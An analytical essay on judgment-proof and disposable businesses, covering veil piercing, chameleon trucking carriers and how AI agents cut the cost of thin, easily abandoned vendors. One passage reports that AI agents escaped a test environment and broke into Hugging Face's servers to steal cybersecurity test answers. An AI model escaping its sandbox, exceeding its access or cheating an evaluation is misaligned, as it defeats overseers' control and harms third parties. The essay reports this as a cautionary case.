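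White replied in *Corporate judgment proofing* (1998) that this was not happening. White used Compustat, a database of almost all American public companies, to examine secured debt, the ratio of assets to liabilities, and insurance, and called LoPucki's story "fictional". Listokin (2008) found that companies with high exposure to tort claims have unusually little secured debt, the opposite of what one would expect if they were using it to keep assets from victims. Benmelech, Kumar and Rajan note in *Debt and Assets* (2025) that companies also often resist giving lenders any security.

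White seems to have won the argument about large public companies. But White granted that most individuals "have always been judgment proof", and set private companies aside because few of them could do enough harm to cause a serious social problem. Gilles (2006) points out in *The Judgment-Proof Society* that the scholars who debated LoPucki's thesis did not explore its remarks on individuals and small businesses. White's data are therefore little help in judging a vendor with $4,000. Thousands of such vendors in one market might add up to a serious problem, though each is a small one.

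Creditors also restrain small vendors less than they restrain large companies. White argues that lenders and other contract creditors keep large businesses from operating without assets of their own. Lenders do this to protect their loans, but they can protect a loan to a small company more easily. LoPucki notes that banks routinely ask the owners of such companies for a personal guarantee, which makes the owner personally liable to the bank but not to an accident victim. A vendor that needs little more than a laptop and a subscription to an AI model may not borrow at all.

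LoPucki expected contract liability to survive because clients could ask for the same guarantee, as the wholesaler could have done with the bookkeeper. The warehouse workers whose bank details leaked had no way to ask for one, and LoPucki warns that even clients often discover too late that the firm they have a right to sue has no money.

Tax and management costs give a small vendor little reason not to split its business into several companies. Under the graduated tax rates of the 1950s, owners could pay less tax by splitting their companies. The flat federal rate in force since 2018 has removed that advantage but does not penalise splitting. Management can stay in one place, as it did in the taxi fleets. The main extra burden is paperwork, because each company needs its own accounts, contracts and bank balance.

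Schwarcz's *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999) took a view closer to White's. According to Mooney's summary in *Judgment proofing, bankruptcy policy, and the dark side of tort liability*, Schwarcz thought companies were unlikely to shield assets through deals with independent parties. They were more likely to do so through deals with connected parties, but he thought existing law could deal with those cases. An owner who moves money between her own companies controls both sides of the deal, so the outcome depends on how willing courts are to intervene.

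### When courts make the owner pay

In *Walkovszky* the New York Court of Appeals refused to hold Carlton personally liable on the facts alleged. It held that people may form a company specifically to escape personal liability, and that Carlton did not have to pay merely because Seon's assets and insurance were too small. Otherwise, the court reasoned, thousands of drivers who each owned a single cab through a company would be personally liable too. It said that if $10,000 of insurance was too little, the legislature should raise the minimum.

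The court left Walkovszky two possible routes. If he could show that the ten companies were really one business, all ten would owe him damages, but Carlton personally would not. To hold Carlton liable, he would have to show that Carlton was running the cabs as a personal business and moving money in and out of the companies at will. The complaint had not alleged this in enough detail, but the court allowed him to amend it. In 1968 an intermediate court let the amended complaint proceed, with one judge dissenting, in a ruling also called *Walkovszky v. Carlton*.

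Judge Keating, who dissented in 1966, would have held all the shareholders liable because they had deliberately given the companies too little capital, had drained the income and could have afforded more insurance. The dissent drew on *Minton v. Cavaney*, a California case about a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that ran the pool had never had substantial assets, and the court held one of its organisers personally liable. Under the rule in that case, owners may have to pay if they provide too little capital and take an active part in running the company. The owner of the migration business fits that description well, so the wholesaler would have a better argument in California than in New York.

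Courts "rarely, if ever" pierce the veil for lack of capital alone, according to a 2014 study by Macey and Mitts that Akey and Appel cite. Akey and Appel list the usual grounds as fraud, neglect of corporate formalities and treating the company as the owner's "alter ego". After *Bestfoods*, pollution rose in the regions where veil piercing replaced a broader test, so parent companies there evidently found veil piercing less of a threat. The share of decided cases in which courts pierce the veil is a poor measure of an owner's risk, since victims with weak evidence rarely sue and owners with messy accounts have good reason to settle.

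These grounds favour an owner who plans ahead. If she keeps orderly accounts for each of ten companies and never mixes her own money with theirs, she is harder to reach than a disorganised owner whose single company has the same $4,000. But the careful owner may be the one who intended to leave her victims with nothing.

Even a claimant who can hold the company's owner personally liable may collect little. According to Gilles, state and federal law protect much of a person's income, home and retirement savings from creditors, and bankruptcy can cancel what is left of the debt. American injury lawyers usually work for about a third of what they recover, and Gilles estimates that claims below roughly $5,000 are not worth bringing. The wholesaler has lost $100,000, but the migration business has only $4,000 and its accounts are tidy, so a lawyer would probably advise the wholesaler not to sue.

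## Closing one company and opening another

The wholesaler might find nobody to sue, and so might not collect even the migration business's $4,000. The owner may have shut the company and left only a trade name on an invoice. Earlier economists usually treated a missing defendant and a penniless one as the same problem, but *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) separates them. It uses "judgment-proof" only for penniless injurers, and "disappearing defendants" for injurers who never come before a court.

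An injurer can disappear in this sense even if it stays where it is, because the victim may be unable to prove who caused the harm or may decide that a lawsuit would cost more than it would bring in. If the wholesaler takes its lawyer's advice not to sue, the migration business is a disappearing defendant as well as a judgment-proof one.

### Different problems, different remedies

A lack of assets puts a ceiling on what a vendor pays, while a chance of escape reduces every payment in the same proportion. If victims succeed in claiming after a fraction a of accidents, a vendor with ample assets minimises

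x + a·p(x)L

If a is one half in the worked example, an accident costs the vendor $50,000 on average, so it takes the same care as a vendor that always faces a claim but owns only $50,000. It spends $1,609 on care, and the accident risk is 2 per cent.

The match does not hold for precautions that make accidents smaller, such as converting the ledgers in batches, which cuts the loss by two-thirds. At a 3 per cent risk of failure, converting in batches saves a rich vendor that escapes half its claims about $1,000 in expected damages, but saves nothing for a vendor that has $30,000 in assets and never escapes a claim.

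A court can make up for the chance that a vendor escapes by raising the award. If victims catch a rich vendor half the time, doubling damages to $200,000 brings its average loss back to $100,000 and its spending on care back to $2,303. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call such punitive damages the typical solution for disappearing defendants. But a vendor with only $30,000 that escapes half its claims loses $15,000 on average and spends $405 on care, however large the award.

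Public funds can also help when nobody can identify the injurer. The American Superfund law set up a trust fund, financed partly by a tax on petroleum and chemicals, to clean up contaminated sites of this kind. A European Union directive lets public authorities do the repairs themselves as a last resort. A fund repairs damage but deters little, because a careless firm pays the same tax as a careful one. If the vendor lacks the money to pay for the damage, somebody has to set money aside before the accident or pay in the vendor's place.

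Both problems arise when an owner closes one company and opens another. The wholesaler can find the old company, but it has no assets. The new company may have money, but the wholesaler does not know that the same person owns it.

### What an owner loses by walking away

An owner who abandons a company but means to stay in business loses the assets left in it, A. She also pays k to set up a replacement, which covers filing fees, new accounts and the days before the first order. Finally, she gives up R, the value of the old name, meaning the extra profit it would have earned her compared with an unknown one. An accident can therefore cost her at most A + k + R, and this sum replaces the vendor's assets, y, in the formula for care:

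x = 1,000 × ln((A + k + R)/10,000)

Suppose that A is $2,000, k is $500 and the company's name is worth nothing. The owner has $2,500 to lose, well below the $10,000 at which spending on care becomes worthwhile for her, so she spends nothing on it and one job in ten goes wrong. She expects to lose $250 per job and to need a new company about once every ten jobs. Her clients expect to lose $9,800 per job after collecting what the company has left.

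A name worth $40,000 raises her possible loss to $42,500. Under strict liability, she then spends about $1,447 on care, and the accident risk falls to 2.4 per cent.

| Value of the name (R) | Most she can lose | Care under strict liability | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,500 | $0 | 10% |
| $20,000 | $22,500 | $811 | 4.4% |
| $40,000 | $42,500 | $1,447 | 2.4% |
| $97,500 | $100,000 | $2,303 | 1% |

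In every row the wholesaler can collect only $2,000 from the company, because it cannot seize the owner's future profits. The owner's name may still help victims with smaller claims. An owner whose name is worth $40,000 would do better to pay a $20,000 loss from her own savings if paying would save the name, even though limited liability allows her to refuse.

Under negligence, $42,500 is above the threshold of about $36,800, so this owner would take full care if clients forgive accidents that happen despite it. They may not, because a client can easily see that its records are gone but can't easily tell whether the vendor made a checked backup. If the owner loses her reputation after every accident, that loss works like strict liability, whatever rule the courts apply.

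### When a good name is worth keeping

A name has value only if its owner earns more under it than she would under a new one. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) calculates how much more a seller must earn to stay honest when no court enforces promises. In the model, buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but afterwards they share everything they learn with one another, so a firm that cheats loses all its future sales. A firm therefore stays honest only if the present value of its future profits exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

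For example, a name that brings in an extra $2,000 of profit a year is worth $40,000 at an interest rate of 5 per cent. Suppose a bookkeeper with such a name has promised that an accountant will review every client's books, and she could save $30,000 by skipping the reviews until her clients noticed. She has reason to keep the promise, because her name is worth more than she would save. If the name brought in only $1,000 a year, it would be worth $20,000 and she would gain by breaking the promise.

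Fierce price competition can therefore destroy a firm's reason to be honest, because a firm that sells at cost has no future profit to lose. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers who want high quality must pay more than it costs to produce, and that sensible buyers will distrust anyone who offers it for less. New firms then compete for the extra profit by spending money on things that are worth little to anyone else, such as a sign with the firm's name or a carpet cut to fit the shop. This spending works like collateral because the firm loses it if its customers leave. Advertising can reassure buyers for the same reason, even if it contains no information about the product. A vendor with a laptop and a model subscription has hardly any such collateral.

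Honesty is easier to sustain in Klein and Leffler's model than in the migration business, because their buyers always discover poor quality after one purchase. A migration vendor that takes no care still has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten jobs without an accident, against 90 per cent for one that takes full care, so a short run of satisfied clients is weak evidence of care. If everyone knows when a firm will close, no price is high enough to keep it honest, because it has no later sales to lose. Klein and Leffler think a higher price can still work if buyers don't know the date, although some of them will deal with a firm in its last days and be cheated.

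Most importantly, Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know which firm they are dealing with. In a footnote, they also rule out a firm returning to the industry under a new name, which is what disposable vendors do.

### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a market in which anyone can take a new name for free. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see the full record attached to a name. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

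If names were permanent, players could punish each cheat in the next round, and almost everyone would cooperate. When new names are free, a cheat can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating with everyone after a single offence, but then one mistake, or one person who enjoys causing trouble, would end cooperation across the whole market.

A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers earn good treatment by cooperating with established players, who often take advantage of them. An established player who cheats and changes her name has to go through this again, so she gains nothing. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave in each round, the players together earn about 5 per cent less than they would with full cooperation.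 Honest newcomers lose out at the start and recover only part of the loss later, when they take advantage of newcomers in their turn.

Real markets have similar customs. Friedman and Resnick mention that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and that playing-card traders with no record must send their cards first. A new migration vendor might do its first jobs below cost, or wait for its fee until the client has checked the files.

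R comes from the dues. An established name is worth $40,000 only if starting without one costs about that much, so a market that uses reputation to deter disposable vendors also puts every honest newcomer at a $40,000 disadvantage.

R may also often be small. Friedman and Resnick cite two studies of eBay, which suggest that negative comments lowered sellers' prices for some kinds of product but which found no clear effect from positive comments. If clients treat an unknown vendor almost as well as one with a good record, an owner with a bad record gains a lot by changing her name.

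An entry fee would raise k instead. In the worked example, an owner with $2,000 in her company and no reputation spends on care only if k exceeds $8,000. Friedman and Resnick object that a fee large enough to stop a wealthy player from cheating and re-entering may be more than a poor but honest one can afford.

They prefer a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once in a given market. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies one name, and a cryptographic technique called a blind signature keeps the intermediary from learning which name it has certified. A cheat then cannot return with a new certified name and a clean record, yet nobody has to trade under their real name. Other clients could avoid the vendor that destroyed the wholesaler's records, but the wholesaler still would not know whom to sue.

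### Trucking firms that reopen under new numbers

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) gives every interstate trucking company in the United States a number and files its crashes, inspections and fines under that number. Some owners with bad records close the company and register a new one, which starts with a clean record. The industry calls the new company a chameleon carrier.

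GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the case that drew attention to the practice. In August 2008 a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. Investigators found that the operator was a "chameleon", a new registration of a carrier that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration had ordered off the road two months earlier. At that time the agency had no process for catching applicants who reused an old firm's name, address and telephone number.

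Some owners hardly tried to hide that their new company was the old one. In a 2009 investigation, GAO identified 20 bus companies that were probably old ones under new names. One in California kept its predecessor's brochures and business cards on the counter. The FMCSA had closed the predecessor over an unpaid fine of about $5,000.

Starting again was cheap in 2012, when an application for authority to carry goods or passengers for hire cost $300 and the fine for a first attempt to evade the rules was $200 to $500. FMCSA officials told GAO that they had to avoid setting fines too low or too high, because carriers treat a low fine as a business expense and may reopen under a new name to avoid a high one. The A + k + R formula likewise implies that raising a fine above that sum adds no deterrence, because the owner can escape it by walking away.

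### How GAO looked for them

GAO compared the firms that registered between 2005 and 2010 with every carrier registered since 1974. It gave each pair a score:

score = (company name × officer's name) + 2(social security number) + 2(employer number) + 2(Dun & Bradstreet number) + telephone + 0.5(address)

Each item scores 1 if the two firms match on it and 0 otherwise. (A Dun & Bradstreet number identifies a business location.) A match on company name counts only if an officer's name also matches, because unrelated firms often choose the same name. A shared address gets little weight because about 10 million pairs of carriers had one.

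GAO set the threshold at 1.5 and added a test of motive. The old firm must have gone bankrupt, had a severe crash, or received a fine, a closure order or a failing safety rating before the new one registered. GAO found 759 suspect applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Part of the increase reflects growth in the industry, as the total number of applicants rose by 33 per cent. The suspects' share of applicants rose only from 1.5 to 1.7 per cent.

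A match does not prove that a firm is a chameleon, because owners also re-register after a divorce, a death or a move, and unrelated firms can resemble each other by chance. GAO therefore checked whether old carriers with a motive matched new applicants more often than those without one. In 2009, 1,198 of 207,146 carriers with a motive had a match, compared with 2,064 of 910,160 without one, so carriers with a motive were 2.6 times as likely to have a match. If innocent matches were equally common in both groups, they would account for about 470 of the 1,198, and the other 730 or so would need another explanation.

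Evasion is the obvious explanation, but there are others. A bankrupt owner may start again without trying to hide anything, and a large carrier is more likely both to have had a crash and to own related firms. GAO also chose the threshold that gave the strongest link with motive, which makes the result look slightly stronger than it is.

The method also misses some chameleons. Officials told GAO that owners may name a spouse or other relative as the new firm's officer, and the FMCSA pointed out that a carrier can change its identity before anyone records a violation. So the true number could be higher or lower than GAO's count.

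By the end of 2010, 18 per cent of the suspects had been in a severe crash, meaning one that killed or injured someone, compared with 6 per cent of other new carriers. The suspects' crashes had killed 217 people. Some of the gap may arise because GAO included applicants that never put a truck on the road, and an owner who re-registers to keep an existing fleet running is less likely to be one of them. Even so, a threefold difference is large enough to justify checking the suspects first.

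These figures also suggest that most owners with bad records do not reopen in this way. Fewer than 1 in 100 old carriers with a motive matched a new applicant in 2009, although many of those carriers had probably closed long before. Trucking firms own vehicles and must carry minimum liability insurance, so starting again is harder for them than it would be for a migration business.

### Making the new firm answer for the old one

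A claimant who discovers the new company can try to make it pay the old one's debts. Under the usual American rule, a company that buys another's assets does not take on its debts, but GAO lists four exceptions. The buyer is liable if it agreed to take on the debts, if the deal was really a merger, if the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or if the parties made the deal to escape liability.

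State laws differ in ways that an owner can exploit. In Florida, a claim against the new company requires both firms to have the same officers, directors and shareholders, so putting a relative's name on the papers may be enough to defeat it. In New York, a claim is hard to make if the two firms operated at the same time, even briefly. Texas holds the new company liable only if it expressly took on the debt. After a 2010 ruling left the FMCSA unsure whether state or federal law applied, one of its regional offices needed 6 to 12 months for cases that had previously taken 3 to 6 weeks.

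The wholesaler would have to pay for such an investigation itself. If the owner of the migration business keeps $2,000 in her new company too, a successful investigation would bring the wholesaler at most another $2,000.

Regulators can stop a chameleon more easily before it starts work. After the Sherman crash, the FMCSA began to vet every new bus company, and later every household mover. By May 2011 it had examined 5,777 applications and rejected 1,408. Another 527 movers switched their applications to freight, which the agency did not vet, and officials suspected that some did so to avoid the check. Freight carriers made up 94 per cent of GAO's suspected chameleons. GAO recommended using its matching method to choose which freight applicants to vet, and later reported that the FMCSA had agreed and taken action.

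### The SAFE Act and Motus

In February 2026 Representative Harriet Hageman introduced a bill on chameleon carriers, the Safety and Accountability in Freight Enforcement (SAFE) Act. According to her *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers’ true colors* (2026), the bill would have the FMCSA test an automated tool for finding these firms and report within a year on how common they are and how many people they have killed. The agency had no count of its own in 2012 and, judging by the bill, still lacks a good one. On 21 May Representative Dave Taylor offered an amendment to add the bill to a larger highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. As of 9 June the highway bill included the measure but still had to pass the House and the Senate.

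Motus, a new registration system that opened on 19 May 2026, goes further by checking applicants' government identity documents, scanning their faces and having third parties confirm that their businesses are real. Previously an applicant needed only an email address, a name and a physical address, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026). On launch day, before the system could have produced any results, the department promised that the days of "cycling registration numbers" were over.

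Motus should make it harder for an owner to register again without being recognized, so a bad record is more likely to follow her. That would help with carriers that nobody can trace. A face scan protects less against an owner who persuades a relative to register, since the relative's documents and face are genuine. It also adds no money to the company, so a victim with a large claim still depends on the carrier's insurance or on a claim against someone else, such as the freight broker that hired the carrier.

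## What AI agents change in the cost of a thin vendor

The trucking owners who reopened under new numbers still needed trucks, drivers and insurance. AI agents may let a service firm operate without most of what it once needed. That could change all three things its owner loses by abandoning it: the assets left in the company (A), the cost of setting up a replacement (k) and the value of the old name (R).

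### What a service firm needs

Ten years ago a migration business might have employed five people. A claimant couldn't seize wages already paid, but the cash the firm kept to pay them was part of A. Recruiting and training a new team would have taken months, which made k large. Employees could also object when the owner skipped a backup, or testify about it later. An owner who uses agents needs less cash, can copy the agents to her next company in minutes, and works with nobody who might object.

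Vendors also need less property and equipment. A claimant can recover money from a rental deposit or a rack of servers, but an owner who works from home and rents computing by the hour leaves almost nothing to recover. Cloud computing and remote work had caused much of this change before AI agents could do the work.

An owner who closed a firm used to lose her employees' skill, though she kept her own know-how. She can now rent much of that skill from a model supplier, and she keeps her instructions, scripts and tests as files, so her next company can start work on its first day.

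Agents cannot supply an honest track record, so R, the value of her good name, may be the only thing that still keeps her honest. Purchasing agents can check a vendor's history more easily than a busy manager can, and if they do, R will rise. If they choose on price, or if fake reviews fool them, R will fall. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) lists online reviews, positive or negative, among the favours that a company controlled by software could do for its founder.

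The table puts invented figures on three firms whose jobs carry the same risks as in the earlier worked example, under strict liability.

| Firm | A | k | R | Most the owner can lose | Care | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five employees, known name | $25,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $1,792 | 1.7% |
| AI agents, known name | $2,000 | $500 | $20,000 | $22,500 | $811 | 4.4% |
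| AI agents, unknown name | $2,000 | $500 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 | 10% |

Replacing the staff does not harm the owner's reputation here, but the accident risk still more than doubles. Her reputation is then her only reason to spend anything on care, because A and k together are well below the $10,000 at which care begins to pay for itself.

### Opening a company

State fees are the best-documented part of k. Small American businesses usually organize as limited liability companies (LLCs). Delaware charges $110 to form an LLC and another $50 to process the filing within 24 hours, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Fee Schedule* (2026). Wyoming charges $100, according to Wolters Kluwer's *How to start an LLC in Wyoming*, which also advertises a service that handles the paperwork, starting at $99.

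Delaware also charges each LLC an annual tax, which has risen from $300 to $400 for the 2026 tax year. Maples Group's *Delaware House Bill 400 Introduces New Fee Changes* (2026) notes that companies will first pay the higher amount in 2027. Closing an LLC properly costs $220 plus any tax it owes. An owner can avoid both the fee and the tax by abandoning the LLC, since the company would have no money for Delaware to collect.

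These sums are too small to deter owners. Even if an owner pays Delaware $1,000 for its one-hour service, the fees total $1,110, far less than the $8,000 that would make the owner in the earlier example take care.

The fees for forming a company were also low before AI agents. LoPucki wrote in 2018 that one could form a company in some places in as little as an hour and for as little as $70. Those two figures came from different states, and Delaware charged $1,000 for one-hour service. Agents reduce the other parts of k, such as recruiting, training and the wait before the new firm can do any work.

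Neither Delaware nor Wyoming asks who owns the company. Delaware requires the address of a registered office and the name and address of a registered agent, the person or firm that accepts legal papers on the company's behalf (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). Wyoming requires the company's name and its registered agent's details.

Federal law now does little to fill this gap. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the financial crime unit of the US Treasury. In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting companies formed in the United States, and a final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Only certain foreign companies that register to do business in the country must still report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*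 (2026).

The Treasury also plans to delete what American owners have already reported, according to Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026). The law firm thinks this is "not necessarily" the end of the Act for domestic companies. The statute is still in force, and a later Treasury could write a different rule.

The exemption has little direct effect on the wholesaler, because private claimants could never search FinCEN's register. It affects police and regulators more, because an investigator who suspects that one person is behind five failed vendors now has to rely on registered agents and bank records.

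### Cheap does not mean common

Low costs make disposable vendors possible, but they do not show how many exist. Nobody can count them from state registers, because registration forms do not record whether people or software do a company's work.

Trials of agent-run businesses are also little help in predicting what an independent vendor would own or how long it would last. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude try to run a small shop. The trial tested whether an agent could manage a business at all. Because a large company stood behind the shop, its history is no guide to what an independent vendor would do without that backing.

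Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, writes that thousands of people have launched OpenClaw bots, open-source agents that anyone can run on their own machine with any model. This is decent evidence that launching an agent is easy, but a bot on someone's computer is not a business with clients and debts. Pearson also describes an agent under a shell company that has an owner on paper and no means of paying claims. That is a fair description of a thin vendor, but Pearson presents it as a possibility, not an actual example.

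The prediction that AI agents will increase the number of thin vendors is therefore an inference from costs. Testing it would require the kind of matching GAO did for truckers, with data on what each vendor owned when it closed and whether its owner reappeared.

### Companies without owners

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) describes how a vendor might have no owner. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner. She adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's internal rules, under which a particular piece of software determines what the LLC does. She transfers the software and any machines to the LLC and then resigns, leaving it without an owner. The LLC can still sign contracts, own property and go to court.

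The legal scholar Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue once its last member had left. Bayern defends the method but also offers another that avoids this problem. The founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each LLC still has a member, though no person owns or runs either. Bayern argues that if the courts of a single state accept such companies, other states will almost certainly recognise them.

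LoPucki tried something similar with a corporation, forming BA 230 Corporation in Delaware under a certificate that gives it no board of directors and makes an LLC its manager. Delaware accepted the filing, which is good evidence of what a registry will accept, but a court might take a different view if somebody sued.

LoPucki thinks companies controlled by software would be harder to deter than companies controlled by people. A government cannot jail the software, and friends and relatives cannot shame it. The software can also copy itself into a new company in another state and dissolve the old one. A court has grounds to treat several copies of a company as one business when the same person runs them all, but software can give each copy its own controller. LoPucki expects that some founders would give software control of a company to escape liability for whatever it did later.

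LoPucki is mainly worried about crime and terrorism, and the method is less useful to the owner of a migration business. If she resigned, she would give up control and her legal right to the profits. Ordinary limited liability lets her keep both and already protects her savings. She could program the company to send her its surplus, a possibility LoPucki mentions, but a court would then have good reason to ask whether she had really left.

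If an ownerless company fails, no person loses A, k or R. The threat of damages can then influence only the software, and only if the software acts to avoid losing money. Bayern notes that the company would lose its lawsuits by default unless it had some way of hiring a lawyer. If the company had no money, though, it would have nothing to lose from a default judgment.

### One fault, a thousand claims

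Agents also let a small firm serve far more clients, which can make it judgment-proof even if it has respectable assets. In *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026) propose insurance for AI legal services. They explain that early-stage companies with little money can offer automated legal help to thousands of people at low cost, but might be unable to cover even a fraction of the losses from a systematic error.

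Suppose a legal service with $100,000 in assets handles 1,000 small claims a year, each worth $1,000 and each for a different client. If human staff prepared the papers and missed 1 per cent of filing deadlines, about ten clients would lose their claims each year. The service would owe them $10,000 in total, which it could pay.

Now suppose a single agent calculates all the deadlines and has a 1 per cent chance each year of getting every one of them wrong. The expected harm is still $10,000 a year, but if the agent fails, the firm owes $1 million. The firm would pay out its $100,000, and each client would get $100. The firm's expected loss is only $1,000 a year, so halving the risk would save it $500 instead of $5,000.

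The firm also has little reason to limit the damage, just as a vendor with few assets gains nothing by converting ledgers in batches. Trying each new version of the agent on 100 clients first would cut the largest possible loss from $1 million to $100,000, but the smaller loss would still bankrupt the firm.

Shared faults also make a track record less informative. If mistakes happen separately, a firm that misses 10 per cent of deadlines fails about 100 clients a year and a firm that misses 1 per cent fails about ten, so clients who compare notes can soon tell them apart. But if a single fault affects every client at once, a firm with a 10 per cent annual risk of such a fault has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a year without one and a 59 per cent chance of getting through five.

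Scale also has advantages. One $500 test of a shared agent protects all 1,000 clients for 50 cents each. If the firm's reputation earns it an extra $20 a year per client, that reputation is worth $400,000 at an interest rate of 5 per cent. The owner then has $500,000 to lose and a strong reason to run the test, although the clients could still collect only $100,000. The danger is greatest when a firm has signed up many clients but has not yet earned much from them, which is roughly the position of an early-stage company.

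Amir and colleagues add that many providers disclaim liability in their terms of service by describing what they sell as "legal information" or "self-help" instead of advice. They cite the terms of six providers, including DoNotPay. They infer their point about systematic errors from how such firms work, and don't support it with balance sheets or a recorded mass failure. The point still seems sound, because clients who rely on the same software are exposed to the same bugs.

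### What holds back endless new companies

Arbel and colleagues expect fewer throwaway companies than these costs might suggest. They propose a new type of company for AI agents to run, with a human owner on public record. In a footnote, they address the worry that agents would create one for every copy of themselves. They argue that each company would cost money to register and need its own capital, and that splitting a business into many pieces would make it harder to run. They give the example of AT&T, which has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

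Their wider argument gives a stronger reason. An agent needs money and computing power to do anything, so an agent that manages a company has reason to protect the company's assets. A company that squanders them on damages or bad deals goes out of business. Companies that last can build reputations, and clients with a lot at stake may refuse to deal with a vendor that looks unable to pay.

The footnote cites no data, but Delaware's fees partly support its claim. A separate company for each job costs $510 in its first year if the owner pays the annual tax, so nobody would open one for a job that brings in $300. That rules out millions of companies, but an owner can save money with far fewer. The owner in the earlier example saved about $23,000 on care by dividing her business among ten companies. The nine extra companies would cost her $4,590 in Delaware fees and tax for the first year, a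 fifth of what she saved.

The argument about capital does not apply to ordinary companies, since neither Delaware nor Wyoming requires an LLC to hold a minimum amount of capital. AT&T is also a poor comparison for a small vendor. The New York family that ran 300 cabs through 150 companies is a closer one, and it did so in the 1950s, when clerks had to do all the paperwork that agents can now do. Arbel and colleagues themselves cite "the ease of spinning up new entities" as a reason for courts to be stricter with owners who abuse those entities. They also doubt that market pressure will be enough, because accident victims do not choose who harms them and some clients prefer not to look too closely.

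Banks and payment firms are a more practical obstacle. American banks must have procedures for establishing who their customers really are. Arbel and colleagues describe how a bank, before lending to an LLC, checks the state register and contacts the managers, which can involve phone calls, notarised documents or meetings. Card networks expect the firms that sign up merchants to screen those merchants for illegal activity and deceptive marketing. Suppliers of AI models authenticate users with digital tokens, which prove only that the user holds the right key.

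Such checks could slow an owner down. If she earns $500 a week and has to wait two weeks for a bank account, k rises by $1,000. The delay would have to be 15 weeks for k to reach $8,000, the level at which care becomes profitable. She can also avoid the wait by setting up her next company and its bank account before she needs them.

The checks work better against software that has no owner. Pearson suggests requiring registered credentials to buy computing power, which every AI system needs. Pearson concedes that some sellers would not comply, some agents would run on private hardware or use stolen credentials, and an agent could pay a person to open an account for it. Such a rule would catch only agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with".

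The owner of the migration business would pass all these checks honestly, because she is a real person with real documents. The bank checks her identity but has no duty to ask whether she could pay a client $100,000 or whether her last company left a client unpaid. Its records may still help the wholesaler find her, since a court can order the bank to disclose who controlled the account, but they would not make her any more able to pay.

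### Fewer accidents or larger jobs

Better agents might make the problem smaller. Suppose they cut a careless vendor's accident risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, while each $693 spent on care still halves whatever risk remains. On a job that could cause $100,000 of harm, the first dollar of care would then reduce expected harm by only a dollar, so even a vendor that could pay in full would have no reason to spend anything on care. Having only $4,000 would no longer make the migration business less careful than it should be, though the wholesaler would still go uncompensated in the one case in a hundred that went wrong.

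Clients may respond to better agents by trusting them with higher-stakes jobs. If the possible loss grows to $1 million while the risk without care falls to 1 per cent, the efficient level of care returns to $2,303 and the migration business again spends nothing on care. The expected harm is $10,000 a job, the same as before the agents improved. The outcome therefore depends on whether accident rates fall faster than the stakes rise, which would have to be measured on real jobs.

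More capable agents can also cause kinds of harm that weaker ones could not. Pearson recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The incident shows how far a failure can reach beyond the assigned task, though one case can't establish how often agents fail.

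Agents may also make care cheaper, for example by comparing every converted ledger with the original, which would take a person days. If care cost a tenth as much, so that $69 halved the risk, the migration business would find it worth buying for the first time. With $4,000 to lose, it would spend about $139 and cut its accident risk from 10 to 2.5 per cent. A vendor able to pay the full $100,000 would spend about $461 and cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, so the migration business would still be 25 times as likely to destroy the wholesaler's records.

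## How a loss travels along a delegation chain

If the firm that destroyed the records has no money, the wholesaler can still recover its loss from another firm in the chain that owes it damages and can pay. Suppose the chain is one firm longer. The migration business's agent hires a file-conversion business, whose agent produces the empty copies and deletes the originals. The conversion business has $5,000, the migration business has $4,000, and the wholesaler has still lost $100,000.

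### Whom the wholesaler can sue

The wholesaler has a contract only with the bookkeeper, so the rule of privity normally prevents it from suing the migration and conversion firms for breach of contract. Courts make an exception when the parties to a contract intended it to benefit an outsider, but these two firms may never have heard of the wholesaler.

A tort claim needs no contract, but courts often reject tort claims for "pure economic loss", which *The Economic Loss Rule* (Farnsworth, 2015) defines as a loss of money without personal injury or property damage. If a mover drops a box on a passer-by's foot, the passer-by can sue. But if a town hires a consultant who wrongly reports that a builder's work is substandard, the builder cannot make the consultant pay for redoing the work, because the consultant was working for the town. The wholesaler is in much the same position as the builder,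 because the conversion business was working for the migration business.

Farnsworth, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's restatement of this area of law, gives two main reasons for the restriction. People who lose money in a deal could usually have dealt with the risk beforehand, by contract or insurance. Financial losses also spread easily. One late delivery can cost a retailer and all its customers money, and a small mistake could ruin a supplier that owed damages to all of them.

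Farnsworth adds that the victims can often use their own contracts to collect instead from "whoever lies between them and the defendant". This works when the firm in between has money, but in a chain of thinly capitalized vendors it may have none.

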